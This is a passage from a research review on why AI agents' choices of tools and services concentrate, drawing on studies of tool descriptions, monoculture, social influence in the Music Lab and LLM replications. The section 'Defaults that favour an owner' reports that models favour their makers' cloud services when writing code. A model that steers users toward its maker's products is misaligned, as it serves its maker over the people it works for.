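With three tools on offer, parameter schemas had the largest clear effect in 19 of 30 combinations of model and task, counting two wordings of the pull requests separately. Their median $\beta$ among clear effects was 3.82, which multiplies a tool's odds of selection by about 46. The median for server names was 1.48, which multiplies the odds by about four. Models usually preferred tools that listed their inputs separately to tools that bundled them into one object. For creating a GitHub issue, all five models chose a tool with separate inputs in at least 93% of trials. Descriptions that explained the inputs also helped,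 while tool names rarely mattered.

Blankenstein and colleagues found that parameters were the least important of the fields they altered, which is compatible with Li and colleagues' result. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text that explains the parameters for every service in a group, but left the services' different descriptions in place. Li and colleagues changed the names and structure of the inputs in tools that were otherwise the same, so the models had little else to distinguish the tools by.

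Some of these preferences look like attempts to judge which tool fits the request. When a request named a GitHub repository and its owner separately, all five models favoured the tool with two separate fields. When the request gave them as a single path, the preference weakened in every model and reversed in Qwen3.7-Plus. The models also chose an email tool less often when its recipient field was named "recipient_id", but this effect almost disappeared when that field and the rival tool's field had the same explanation. The models had probably assumed, reasonably but wrongly, that "recipient_id" meant an identification number and not an email address.

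A wording advantage may also fade when rivals copy it. When only one of three email tools had a fuller description, Gemini 3.5 Flash strongly favoured that tool ($\beta$ = 3.50), but when two tools had fuller descriptions, it favoured the one with the short description ($\beta$ = −1.83).

### Compatibility

The models did much better when a request ruled out one of the tools. Li and colleagues offered two email tools, only one of which could send a copy to a second address. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose the tool that could send one about half the time, and mostly took whichever was listed first. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. If most users need a feature that only one tool has, that tool will dominate because it meets their needs.

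A misleading label could still interfere with tool choice. When the compatible tool also named its recipient field "recipient_id", three of the five models chose that tool in only 53 to 67% of the trials that asked for a copy.

Compatibility can also spread choices out, because projects differ in what they already use. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* points to early evidence that coding agents use a more diverse set of libraries when working in established projects. This kind of compatibility depends on the job rather than on the tool's popularity. But if a tool is useful because many others have adopted it, its popularity does feed back into later choices, as in Arthur's account of lock-in.

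### Defaults that favour an owner

Many companies that make models also sell cloud services. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their makers' services when writing code. It used 20 programming scenarios in which several companies offered a suitable service, and compared ten models from companies tied to those services with three from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no such tie. In one messaging scenario, Amazon's models used Amazon's service, while all the others used Google's.

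Subtracting the independent models' choices removes much of any preference shared by all models, such as one for well-known services. When the models wrote single pieces of code, six of the ten still favoured their own company's services by a statistically clear margin, up to 18.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All seven models that could work as agents and build ten-file projects favoured their own company's services when they did so, and Gemini's margin rose to 39.2 points. Listing the alternatives in the prompt reduced the margin for some models and increased it for others.

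Early choices also carried over to unrelated files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of its choices in later files that had no technical need to match. A constant preference for Google could explain much of that. Qwen 3.6 Plus began with its owner Alibaba in only 4.5% of runs but then stayed with Alibaba 77.8% of the time. A constant preference explains that pattern less well, but the 77.8% comes from just nine runs. If the carry-over is real, it is a small feedback loop within one project that doesn't depend on other agents' choices.

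Catal and colleagues do not claim that any company intended this favouritism, and their experiment does not identify a cause. A company's models may have been trained on more of its own documentation than of its rivals'. Favouritism of this kind divides a market among the model makers, and it produces a single winner only if one company's models make most of the choices. *The Invisible Hand (2025)* found that models shared some favourites and differed on others. Across seven models, the median Gini coefficient for the companies whose services appeared in generated code was 0.80, but in some scenarios different models favoured different companies.

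### Algorithmic monoculture

Agents built on the same model share its preferences. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical crops. They proved that monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm does not fail.

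In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. The evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Each additional pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The expected value of a firm's hire is then:

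| This firm uses | Other firm uses evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| its own evaluators | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if both kept their own evaluators. The firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluators would have given it a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates.

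Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers many kinds of ranking error, under two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when it hires after a less accurate rival than after a more accurate one. If both conditions hold, then however good the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms should adopt, even though it leaves both worse off. The loss in the example is small, and a much more accurate algorithm would make both firms better off.

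This result depends on each candidate being hired by only one firm. Any number of agents can install the same software package, so the theorem has little bearing on packages. It is more relevant to services with limited capacity, such as the freight carriers that Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. Fifty AI agents each chose among twenty carriers every day for thirty days. On the first day, when no agent had a history with any carrier, the most popular carrier got between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Given the same set of carriers, agents built on GPT, Claude and Gemini had the same favourite regardless of model, the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers. It was also the favourite when the agents saw each carrier's true reliability instead of its customer ratings.

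Competition for capacity then undid much of this concentration. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum allowed within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. The concentration existed before the market had any history and shrank as history accumulated, which is the opposite of a rich-get-richer process. The agents' initial agreement was probably stronger than it would be in a real market, because all fifty used the same prompt template and differed only in their stated priority.

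Models may not spread out on their own when crowding lowers their payoffs. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture (2026)* distinguishes the similarity models start with from the similarity they adopt because it is rewarded. According to Ezaki and colleagues' summary of its experiments, models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, whereas people diverged. In the freight market, rising prices and full carriers gave agents a visible reason to choose other carriers.

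Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. They take more seriously the objection that it uses information less well than varied algorithms would. Among tools, the loss would resemble an information cascade, even though no agent copies another. If every agent calls the same service, none of them finds out that a neglected rival has improved.

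### Would diligent agents reward better products?

Concentration could also be a sign that agents are choosing well. In notes published in *The economics of agents* (Cowen, 2026), Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, expects agents to act as a "structural subsidy for product quality". People often buy the familiar brand because they don't have time to compare. Collison asks how markets would look if everyone spent at least ten hours researching each purchase, as an agent in effect could. Companies would then gain more from improving a product and less from being well known.

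If this is right, early popularity should matter less, because agents would still find an unknown tool that works better. But choices may not be less concentrated, because perfect judges with the same needs would all choose the same option, however small its advantage. Suppose tool A is worth one point more than tool B, and agents estimate the difference with some random error of size $s$. In the model that Li and colleagues used, an agent picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/s})$. As the error shrinks from 10 points to one point to a tenth of a point, A's share of choices rises from about 52% to 73% to more than 99.9%.

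Collison leaves open whether agents will create superstars in this way or spread demand out by learning what each person wants. In the freight market, agents with different priorities did choose differently. By the last week, those told to put cost first were paying 0.50 per unit on average, and those told to put reliability first were paying 1.48, mostly to different carriers. Needs probably vary less for tools that send email or read a calendar, so careful agents could well settle on one or two of them.

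The argument also depends on agents being good judges. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave agents listings in a mock online shop that were identical except that one was slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the product rated 0.1 stars higher in 28.7% of trials, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose the slightly cheaper one in about 9%. Agents made fewer mistakes when the difference was larger, and newer models made fewer than older ones.

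The models often disagreed about which of the eight real products in a category to buy. One fitness watch got 45% of Claude Sonnet 4's purchases but only about 25% of those by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An update to Gemini moved a substantial share of its purchases to other products. Sellers could also gain sales without improving their products. When another AI model rewrote a product's description, the product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying.

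Those models are now old, and current ones probably miss fewer bargains. But Li and colleagues' experiments with newer models show that wording and list position still determine which tool they choose when the tools work equally well. Collison's prediction is most convincing when one option is clearly better and agents can see that it is, as with the email tool that could send copies. A tool's MCP definition has no standard field for its error rate or speed, so an agent that reads only definitions can't choose a tool for its reliability. This is largely why Collison expects information about quality to become more valuable. He also assumes that agents will act in the consumer's interest, but that assumption is weaker when models favour their makers' services.

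### Rerunning the market

Researchers can tell these causes from cumulative advantage by running several copies of the same market and comparing the winners. They would fix the tools, the requests and the starting popularity counts, then let agents choose in turn while the counts update. The copies would have to be isolated from each other. A second set of copies, with the counts hidden, would show what the same agents choose without popularity signals.

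If different tools win in different copies, early luck decided the outcome. If the same tool wins every time, and by the same margin when the counts are hidden, popularity made no difference. If the same tool wins every time but by more when the counts are visible, that suggests mild feedback that widens an existing lead.

| Cause of the concentration | Winner across reruns | Effect of hiding the counts | What would move the lead |
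|---|---|---|---|
| Shared preference for certain wording | same | none | swapping the tools' descriptions |
| Better quality | same | none | improving a rival |
| Compatibility with the task | same | none | requests without the special requirement |
| Owner's default | same | none | models from another company |
| Mild feedback (α below 1) | same | smaller lead | a change in intrinsic appeal |
| Steep feedback (α above 1), similar tools | varies | winner no longer varies by luck | an early lead for a rival |

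A few runs can mislead. If feedback is steep but one tool is attractive enough to win 80% of the time, it has a 33% chance of winning all of five runs and a 1% chance of winning all of twenty. Shares also vary between runs without feedback. With 100 independent choices and a true share of 60%, two runs typically differ by five or six percentage points, so the copies with hidden counts are needed as a baseline.

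Ezaki and colleagues saw widely different outcomes between runs, but each run had a new set of carriers, which could also explain the differences. When they compared runs that shared the same carriers, they could attribute 76% of the variation in concentration to differences between markets. They note that measuring the role of chance in a market's history would take repeated runs with one fixed set of carriers.

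Feedback could still be steep even if the same tool won in all twenty copies. If all the models prefer that tool from the start, it will take the early lead in every copy, and feedback will then reinforce that lead. To check for this, researchers can start some copies with falsely high counts for a tool that agents rarely choose when counts are hidden. If the agents soon return to their usual favourite, their own preferences are stronger than the feedback. If the unpopular tool stays ahead, the false counts were enough to keep it there.

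## What experiments on people show about inequality and unpredictability

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several copies of a small song market at the same time on a website called the Music Lab. Their experiment is the best-known evidence that popularity can depend on luck. Later experiments raise doubts about how long the effect of luck lasts, and suggest that the order of items in a list can matter more than the popularity counts shown beside them.

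### The Music Lab

The site offered 48 songs by bands its visitors were unlikely to know. Visitors picked a song, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it for free. The 14,341 participants came mostly through Bolt, a website for teenagers, and each took part in one of two experiments between October 2004 and March 2005.

Each experiment had nine "worlds", which were separate copies of the same market. In the one independent world, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In each of the eight influence worlds, about 700 people also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and each person could add at most one to a song's count.

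In the first experiment, the site shuffled the grid of songs for each visitor, so a song's position did not depend on its popularity. In the second, the influence worlds listed the songs from most to least downloaded, while the independent world listed them in random order. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the following figures.

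| Layout in the influence worlds | Chance of playing the top song | Chance of playing a middling song | Gini, independent world | Gini, influence worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in a shuffled grid | about 20% | about 7% | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Counts in a ranked list | almost 50% | about 5% | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Downloads were more unequal in all sixteen influence worlds than in the matching independent world. They were also more unequal in every world with a ranked list than in any world with a grid.

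The researchers measured unpredictability as the average gap in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. With $m_{i,j}$ for the share of song $i$ in world $j$, and $W$ for the number of worlds, it is

$$u_i = \frac{\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|}{W(W-1)/2}.$$

The figure for a whole experiment is the average over the 48 songs.

As a baseline, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent world into two halves of about 700 people each, 1,000 times, and measured the gap between the halves each time. In both experiments, the influence worlds clearly differed more from one another than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the ranked lists than with the grids, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

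### How much quality decided

The Music Lab measured a song's quality by its intrinsic appeal, meaning its share of downloads in the independent world. The songs with the most appeal rarely did badly and those with the least rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. The same song finished first in seven of the eight ranked-list worlds, but in the other it lost to a song that was not especially popular elsewhere.

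Salganik and Watts estimated how much knowing each song's appeal in advance would help predict its share of downloads. Predicting equal shares for all 48 songs in a ranked-list world would have put 38.5% of the downloads on the wrong songs, on average. Predicting the shares from the independent world would have misplaced 32.5%, only about a sixth less. Exact shares are much harder to predict than the order of the songs. When the researchers averaged each song's rank over the eight influence worlds, the averages in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93, which suggests that the luck that mattered a great deal in any one world mostly cancelled out over many.

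A third experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants produced about as much inequality as the earlier ranked lists, but different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds with younger listeners, but it came fifth and sixth in the two influence worlds of the third experiment. A song's popularity in a world from one of these two experiments barely predicted its share in a world from the other. If AI agents need different things from a tool than people do, its popularity among people may be just as poor a guide to how well it will suit agents.

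### Trying before choosing

The counts mainly affected which songs people tried. In the second experiment, people downloaded 40% of the songs they played in the influence worlds and 38% in the independent world. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, describe a later model of the Music Lab data that also implies that popularity influenced what people listened to, but that they judged songs for themselves once they had heard them.

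If so, luck should matter less when people try more of the options. Participants in the third experiment played about seven songs each in the influence worlds, twice as many as in the second, and outcomes there seemed more predictable. Epstein and colleagues also describe a supervised laboratory experiment by Antenore and colleagues with only ten songs, in which everyone had time to play every song. It found no effect of popularity.

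AI agents rarely have this protection, because they usually call a tool without trying the alternatives. If the result is adequate, an agent has no reason to look further.

### False counts

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity can become real by showing false download counts to some of the 12,207 participants in another version of the Music Lab. They let a market run for a while and then reversed its song ranking. The most downloaded song swapped counts with the least downloaded, the second most downloaded with the second least, and so on.

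Most songs then followed their false counts, with those that only appeared popular becoming more popular and those that appeared unpopular getting fewer downloads. But the very best songs eventually recovered. The false counts also made the market worse as a whole, since people downloaded fewer songs and popularity became less closely related to appeal.

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the two worlds with reversed counts. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the swap had put the less appealing song ahead. The better song then gained ground in every one of those pairs. In the pair with the largest swap, the original leader had to recover from last place. Among the second half of participants, it had already drawn level in one world, with 75 downloads to 74, and was well ahead in the other, with 99 to 58. The experiment ended before the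 displayed totals had caught up.

### Early success outside the laboratory

In 2014, van de Rijt and co-authors gave real projects and posts on four websites a small early advantage. On Kickstarter, where people donate to projects they would like to see built, the researchers chose projects that had no donations and gave each one zero, one or four donations. Projects that received four later collected 8.16 times as many donations as those that received none, but only 1.91 times as many as those that received one. The first donation therefore had a larger proportional effect than the next three combined. Despite the extra donations, the researchers found no difference in how many projects reached their funding goals.

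Comparing four donations with one gives a rough idea of the feedback exponent α. If four times the starting count brings 1.91 times as many later choices, α is about 0.5, well below 1, the value at which luck can have a permanent effect. This is only an illustration, because the projects were not direct rivals and the difference between one and four donations could be due to chance.

The 2014 experiments found no significant effect of adding signatures to 200 online petitions. In *Success Breeds Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test with 400 more closely matched petitions and a wider range in the number of signatures added. Petitions that started with more signatures then attracted more, but the effect was small.

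Votes on a social news site had a larger effect. In a study published in 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly added positive or negative votes to comments. An added positive vote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average, but other users tended to correct the rating after an added negative vote. The effect varied by topic and was absent for posts about information technology.

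*Long Tail or Steep Tail?* reports a field experiment on a website that lists wedding vendors. The most popular vendors drew even more interest when customers could see what earlier visitors had clicked. *Culling the Herd* (2016) randomly changed the number of "likes" shown for films on a video-on-demand service and found less herding than earlier experiments had. It tentatively attributes this to what viewers already knew about the films from elsewhere.

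### Self-correction

All these effects could be real and still fade, because a lead shrinks whenever newcomers choose the leading option at a lower rate than its share of past choices. This happened in six earlier experiments that van de Rijt reanalysed.

Goeree and colleagues tested information cascades in a laboratory. Each participant saw a coloured ball and everyone's earlier guesses, then guessed which of two urns the ball came from. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next ones were also wrong. When about 64% were wrong, 57% of the next ones were. Participants gave their own ball more weight than was rational, which cost them money but kept the group from settling on the wrong urn.

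Van de Rijt split the downloads in each influence world of the original Music Lab into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the ranking by intrinsic appeal. The table shows averages over the eight worlds. The benchmark is the correlation for a similar-sized sample from the independent world.

| Layout | Earlier half | Later half | Benchmark for later half |
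|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled grid | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Ranked list | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in fifteen of the sixteen worlds. Correction was nearly complete by the end with the shuffled grid, but a noticeable gap remained with the ranked list. These results are compatible with the large differences in market share that Salganik and colleagues found, because two worlds can rank songs in the same order while the top song takes 10% of downloads in one and 20% in the other.

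Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment that was long enough to show the whole process. Its 5,068 participants answered seven questions with two options each, such as which wallpaper they preferred or which fictional candidate they would vote for. When people saw no counts of earlier choices, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option. Another group saw counts that falsely started with that option ahead by about 93% to 7%. The first hundred people in this group chose it about half the time, which corresponds to an exponent α of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. As its lead shrank, people chose it less often, and the option that most people had chosen without counts ended up ahead on all seven questions.

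The outcome changed in another version of the experiment, where popularity also determined which options people saw. Each participant saw only the options chosen by two randomly selected earlier participants. If both had chosen the same option, the software automatically recorded it as the newcomer's choice. In this version, the worse option stayed ahead on two of the seven questions. A tool search that ranks by usage is similar, because an agent cannot choose a better tool that never reaches its shortlist. Van de Rijt concludes that inferior options usually stay successful because of such limits on what people can choose, and less often because people want to follow the crowd.

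That conclusion may be too optimistic for options of similar quality. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) found that even a very small majority can strongly influence people's choices. For example, suppose 47% of people would choose option A on their own, and any visible majority adds six percentage points to the leading option. If A gets ahead by luck, 53% of newcomers choose it, so it stays ahead. If only 35% would choose it on their own, the same effect would raise its share to just 41%, and it would lose its lead. The paper's data fit this pattern: lock-in occurred where the effect of a slight majority exceeded the difference in quality. In van de Rijt's experiment, a slight majority would have needed to add at least nine points to keep the worse option ahead. Many competing tools for AI agents are probably closer in quality than the options in that experiment.

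### List position and visible counts

In the Music Lab's ranked lists, a popular song had a high count beside it and also appeared near the top, where visitors looked first. The independent world had neither counts nor a popularity order, so comparing it with the ranked-list worlds cannot separate the two effects. The shuffled grid isolated the effect of the counts, which raised the Gini coefficient from 0.24 to about 0.34 on average. In the ranked list, counts and order together raised it from 0.19 to about 0.50.

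Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, measured the effect of position separately. They showed people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a list of 100 science stories and asked them to vote for the interesting ones. From lists in random order without vote counts, they estimated the chance of a vote as

$$P(\text{vote}) = r_s v_p,$$

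where $r_s$ is the appeal of story $s$ to someone who has seen it and $v_p$ is the chance that people look at position $p$. Appeal varied about fivefold between stories, and a story at the top got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. The least appealing story could therefore get as many votes at the top as the most appealing one got in the middle.

When the researchers then displayed vote counts, the counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. People opened fewer of the full articles, which saved them effort, and the recommendations did not get worse. Those who opened an article voted for it 66% of the time, up from 50% without counts. Hogg and Lerman conclude that the counts directed people's attention and also changed their opinions. The analysis of the Music Lab had not found this effect on opinions.

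Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, varied the order of ten science stories and the visibility of their recommendation counts across 16 worlds with 1,621 participants. Visible counts increased inequality whatever the order. When counts were visible, outcomes were significantly more unpredictable if the stories were ranked by popularity than if they were ranked by estimated quality. With about 100 people in each world, the experiment was too small to show whether visible counts add unpredictability of their own. Each condition had four worlds, and Abeliuk and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 50 per condition to settle one such comparison.

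Epstein and colleagues repeated the Music Lab experiment in 2020 with AI-generated pictures of imaginary hybrid animals. They compared ranked lists with a "cloud" of pictures, where an animal's size could reflect its votes but its position did not strictly depend on them. Showing popularity again led to an unpredictable market with a few big winners. It also made the whole collection more diverse, because different worlds developed different local favourites. AI agents that all use one public catalogue would not get this benefit, because they share the same world.

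For agent tools, list position could be a more serious problem than visible usage counts. Language models often pick whichever of two similar tools comes first, so a catalogue sorted by usage could strongly reinforce the popularity of tools that are already widely used, even if it showed no counts.

### Stars and downloads for software packages

Software developers are a closer comparison for coding agents than music fans are. *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet* found that downloads of software products jumped or dropped when their download rankings changed. The study was observational, so it could not fully separate the influence of other people's choices from the advantage of a higher rank.

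Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested the effect of popularity on 622 new Python packages with public pages on GitHub, where users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. In May 2023, they asked people they knew to star 100 randomly chosen packages. For 25 of those, they also bought 50 stars each from a commercial seller. By the end of the campaign, the typical package that received only the acquaintances' stars had 19 more stars than the untreated packages, and the typical package that also received bought stars had 69 more.

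Neither group gained a detectable number of extra downloads after one month or at four later checks. The added stars also didn't attract further stars or code contributions.

In a second experiment, Shen and Sood used a script to download each of 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times, and compared them with 19,102 untreated packages. The script's downloads appeared in the official figures as intended, but no surge in human downloads followed. Afterwards, the typical treated package gained slightly fewer downloads per day than the typical untreated one.

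Past downloads predicted future downloads in the ordinary records, even though adding downloads had no effect. Lasting differences in how useful the packages are would produce this pattern without any feedback.

The experiments have important limits. Shen and Sood added few stars for ethical reasons, since they were misleading real users, whereas a commercial campaign could add far more over a longer period. Downloads of individual packages also varied enormously, so the second experiment could rule out only increases of more than about 73% in average downloads. The estimates for the typical package are tighter but hard to interpret, because the paper gives its starting downloads as about 20 in one passage and 23,900 in another, and a hundred extra downloads would be noticeable only against the lower figure.

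Many developers may also never have seen the false figures. In the Music Lab, every visitor to an influence world saw the counts for all 48 songs together. A developer had to find a new package's GitHub page before its stars could have any influence, and the download records go into a public database that few people are likely to consult before installing a package. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a small false increase in the counts does not set off runaway growth by itself, but weaker evidence about what developers do when a list shows the counts of rival packages side by side.

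Shen and Sood suggest two further reasons for the lack of an effect. A bad package can break a developer's program or open a security hole, so developers have a strong motive to check its documentation and how actively people maintain it. Developers may also discount stars because they know that anyone can buy them cheaply. The first reason fits the absence of herding on posts about information technology in Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment, but neither experiment tested these explanations. Shen and Sood found no stronger effect among packages that are harder to evaluate, though their sample was too small to rule one out.

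If careful checking protected the developers, the result may not carry over to coding agents that install packages with little human oversight. Shen and Sood propose giving such agents a choice of packages while varying the stars and download counts. This would also remove the ethical reason for small doses, since it would mislead no real users.

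## Whether AI agents follow popularity more than people do

AI agents that saw which songs earlier agents had chosen followed those choices more than people did in the Music Lab, although the most capable models came close to the human level. This result comes from Hashemi and colleagues, who ran the only large experiment that allows the comparison. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents follow install counts when they choose tools, so any such effect has to be inferred from experiments on songs, shopping and tool descriptions.

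### The Music Lab with language models

Hashemi and colleagues used a music generator to make 48 new songs, so that no model could have met the songs or their reputation in training. The agents got titles and lyrics but no sound. Thirteen models took part, and each one filled 17 separate worlds:

- One independent world had 1,440 agents, who saw no counts.
- Eight worlds with "weak influence" had 720 agents each. Beside every title, an agent saw how many recommendations the song already had in that world. The order of the titles was random for each agent.
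- Eight worlds with "strong influence", also of 720 agents, showed the same counts and listed the titles from most to least recommended. The prompt mentioned this order.

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Each agent had an invented listener's age, gender, country and two favourite genres.

Each agent chose in two stages. It first saw all 48 titles and picked exactly four, then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. The counts were visible at both stages, so they could affect which songs an agent read and how it judged them. A song that no agent picked at the first stage could not gain recommendations, however good its lyrics were.

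### How far the counts moved choices

The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the songs' shares of recommendations in an influence world with their shares in the independent world. If song $i$ has share $p_i$ with counts and share $a_i$ without them, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{a_i}.$$

It is zero when the shares are identical. (Hashemi and colleagues added half a recommendation to every song in both worlds, since a song with no recommendations in the independent world would otherwise make the sum infinite.)

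If all 48 songs had equal appeal and the agents in an influence world spread their recommendations evenly over only $m$ of them, the divergence would be $\ln(48/m)$. Under strong influence, the average divergence across the 13 models was 1.19, which in this simplified case corresponds to about 15 songs sharing all the recommendations. The average divergence for people was about a quarter as large, which corresponds to about 35 songs.

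Under weak influence, the models' average divergence was about nine times people's. The ratio was lower under strong influence because sorting the list affected people more than it affected the models. Sorting raised the models' average divergence by 65%, but the two ratios imply that it more than tripled people's.

When the titles were in random order, people strongly favoured those near the top, while most models picked almost evenly from all 48 positions. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people lack the capacity to go through so many titles. If so, some of the apparent human herding under strong influence came from people not reading far down the list, and the comparison understates how much more the models responded to the counts themselves.

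### Early choices and self-correction

The agents' choices also differed more from world to world. Under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model, which is more than the average song's entire share of 2.1%. Two random halves of an independent world differed by only 0.3 points. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, but under strong influence Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

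Hashemi and colleagues measured how much the first few choices mattered by correlating the songs' shares among the first 30 agents in each world with their shares among all later agents. They also correlated the final shares with those in the independent world. The table gives both correlations under strong influence. The capability score is from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, problem-solving and work as an agent. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

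| Population | Reasoning model | Capability score | Match with independent world | Match between first 30 and later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | 21 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 nano | yes | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
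| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 19 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | no | 14 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | no | 11 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 7 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 7 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | no | 6 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | no | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| People | | | 0.56 | 0.72 |

In all 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later popularity better than the songs' intrinsic appeal did. With Gemma 3 4B, the other 690 agents reproduced the early shares almost exactly, and those shares had little to do with what the model preferred on its own. Among people, early downloads were also the better predictor with the sorted list (0.72, against 0.56 for intrinsic appeal), but with the shuffled grid they predicted later downloads poorly (0.32) and intrinsic appeal predicted them well (0.74). Part of the gap between agents and people could be noise, because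 30 agents can make up to 120 recommendations, whereas 30 Music Lab visitors probably made fewer than 50 downloads.

Human choices drifted back towards intrinsic appeal in 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds, as van de Rijt had found. Hashemi and colleagues repeated that calculation for the models and found no reliable drift. The match with the independent world improved from the first half to the second in some worlds and worsened in others, and under strong influence the changes averaged close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models would eventually correct themselves, because a market with a feedback exponent just below 1 does so too slowly for 720 agents to be sure to show it.

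### More capable models herded less

Divergence fell as capability rose. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.851 under strong influence and −0.551 under weak influence, though the weak-influence result was not quite statistically significant. Unpredictability, measured relative to each model's own independent world, also fell as capability rose (−0.733 under strong influence and −0.719 under weak). Models without reasoning diverged 3.2 times as far as reasoning models under strong influence and 2.4 times as far under weak.

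The effects of reasoning and capability are hard to separate because the reasoning models had an average capability score of 32, and the others averaged 11. Neither reliably predicts how much an individual model follows popularity. GPT-5 nano is a reasoning model with a middling score, but it followed early choices almost as closely as the weakest models did. GPT-4o scored only 11 but stayed fairly close to its own preferences. The models also differ in size and training, so the correlation between capability and following popularity doesn't show that capability was the cause.

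Reasoning didn't stop models from considering popularity. Hashemi and colleagues found explicit references to the songs' popularity in every DeepSeek-R1 reasoning log they read. Earlier research on other kinds of social pressure is mixed. According to Hashemi and colleagues' review, Weng and colleagues found that larger models were better at resisting a group's wrong answers, but Perez and colleagues had found that larger models agreed more with the user's stated opinions.

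Stronger models than any of these are now in use, and Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks to keep falling, though it could rise again if agents take on harder tasks, argue with one another or have incentives to agree. For now, models differ a lot in susceptibility, and a developer who gives tool selection to a small, cheap model could be choosing one of the more susceptible ones.

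### How much of the gap with people is real?

The ratios of nine and four are the most dramatic results, but they depend on the measure, because divergence gives extra weight to songs that were unpopular in the independent world. A song that ends up with 10% of recommendations adds 0.46 to the divergence if its independent share was 0.1%, but only 0.16 if it was 2%. Even without counts, the models' choices were much more uneven than people's (an average Gini coefficient of 0.45 against 0.19), so the models probably had more songs with tiny shares. This could inflate their divergence relative to people's. It doesn't explain why models without reasoning diverged most, because their independent choices were more even than those of the reasoning models.

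Inequality gives a different picture. The table shows how much the Gini coefficient rose above each group's independent level.

| Population | Rise under weak influence | Rise under strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| People | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Models without reasoning | 0.34 | 0.44 |

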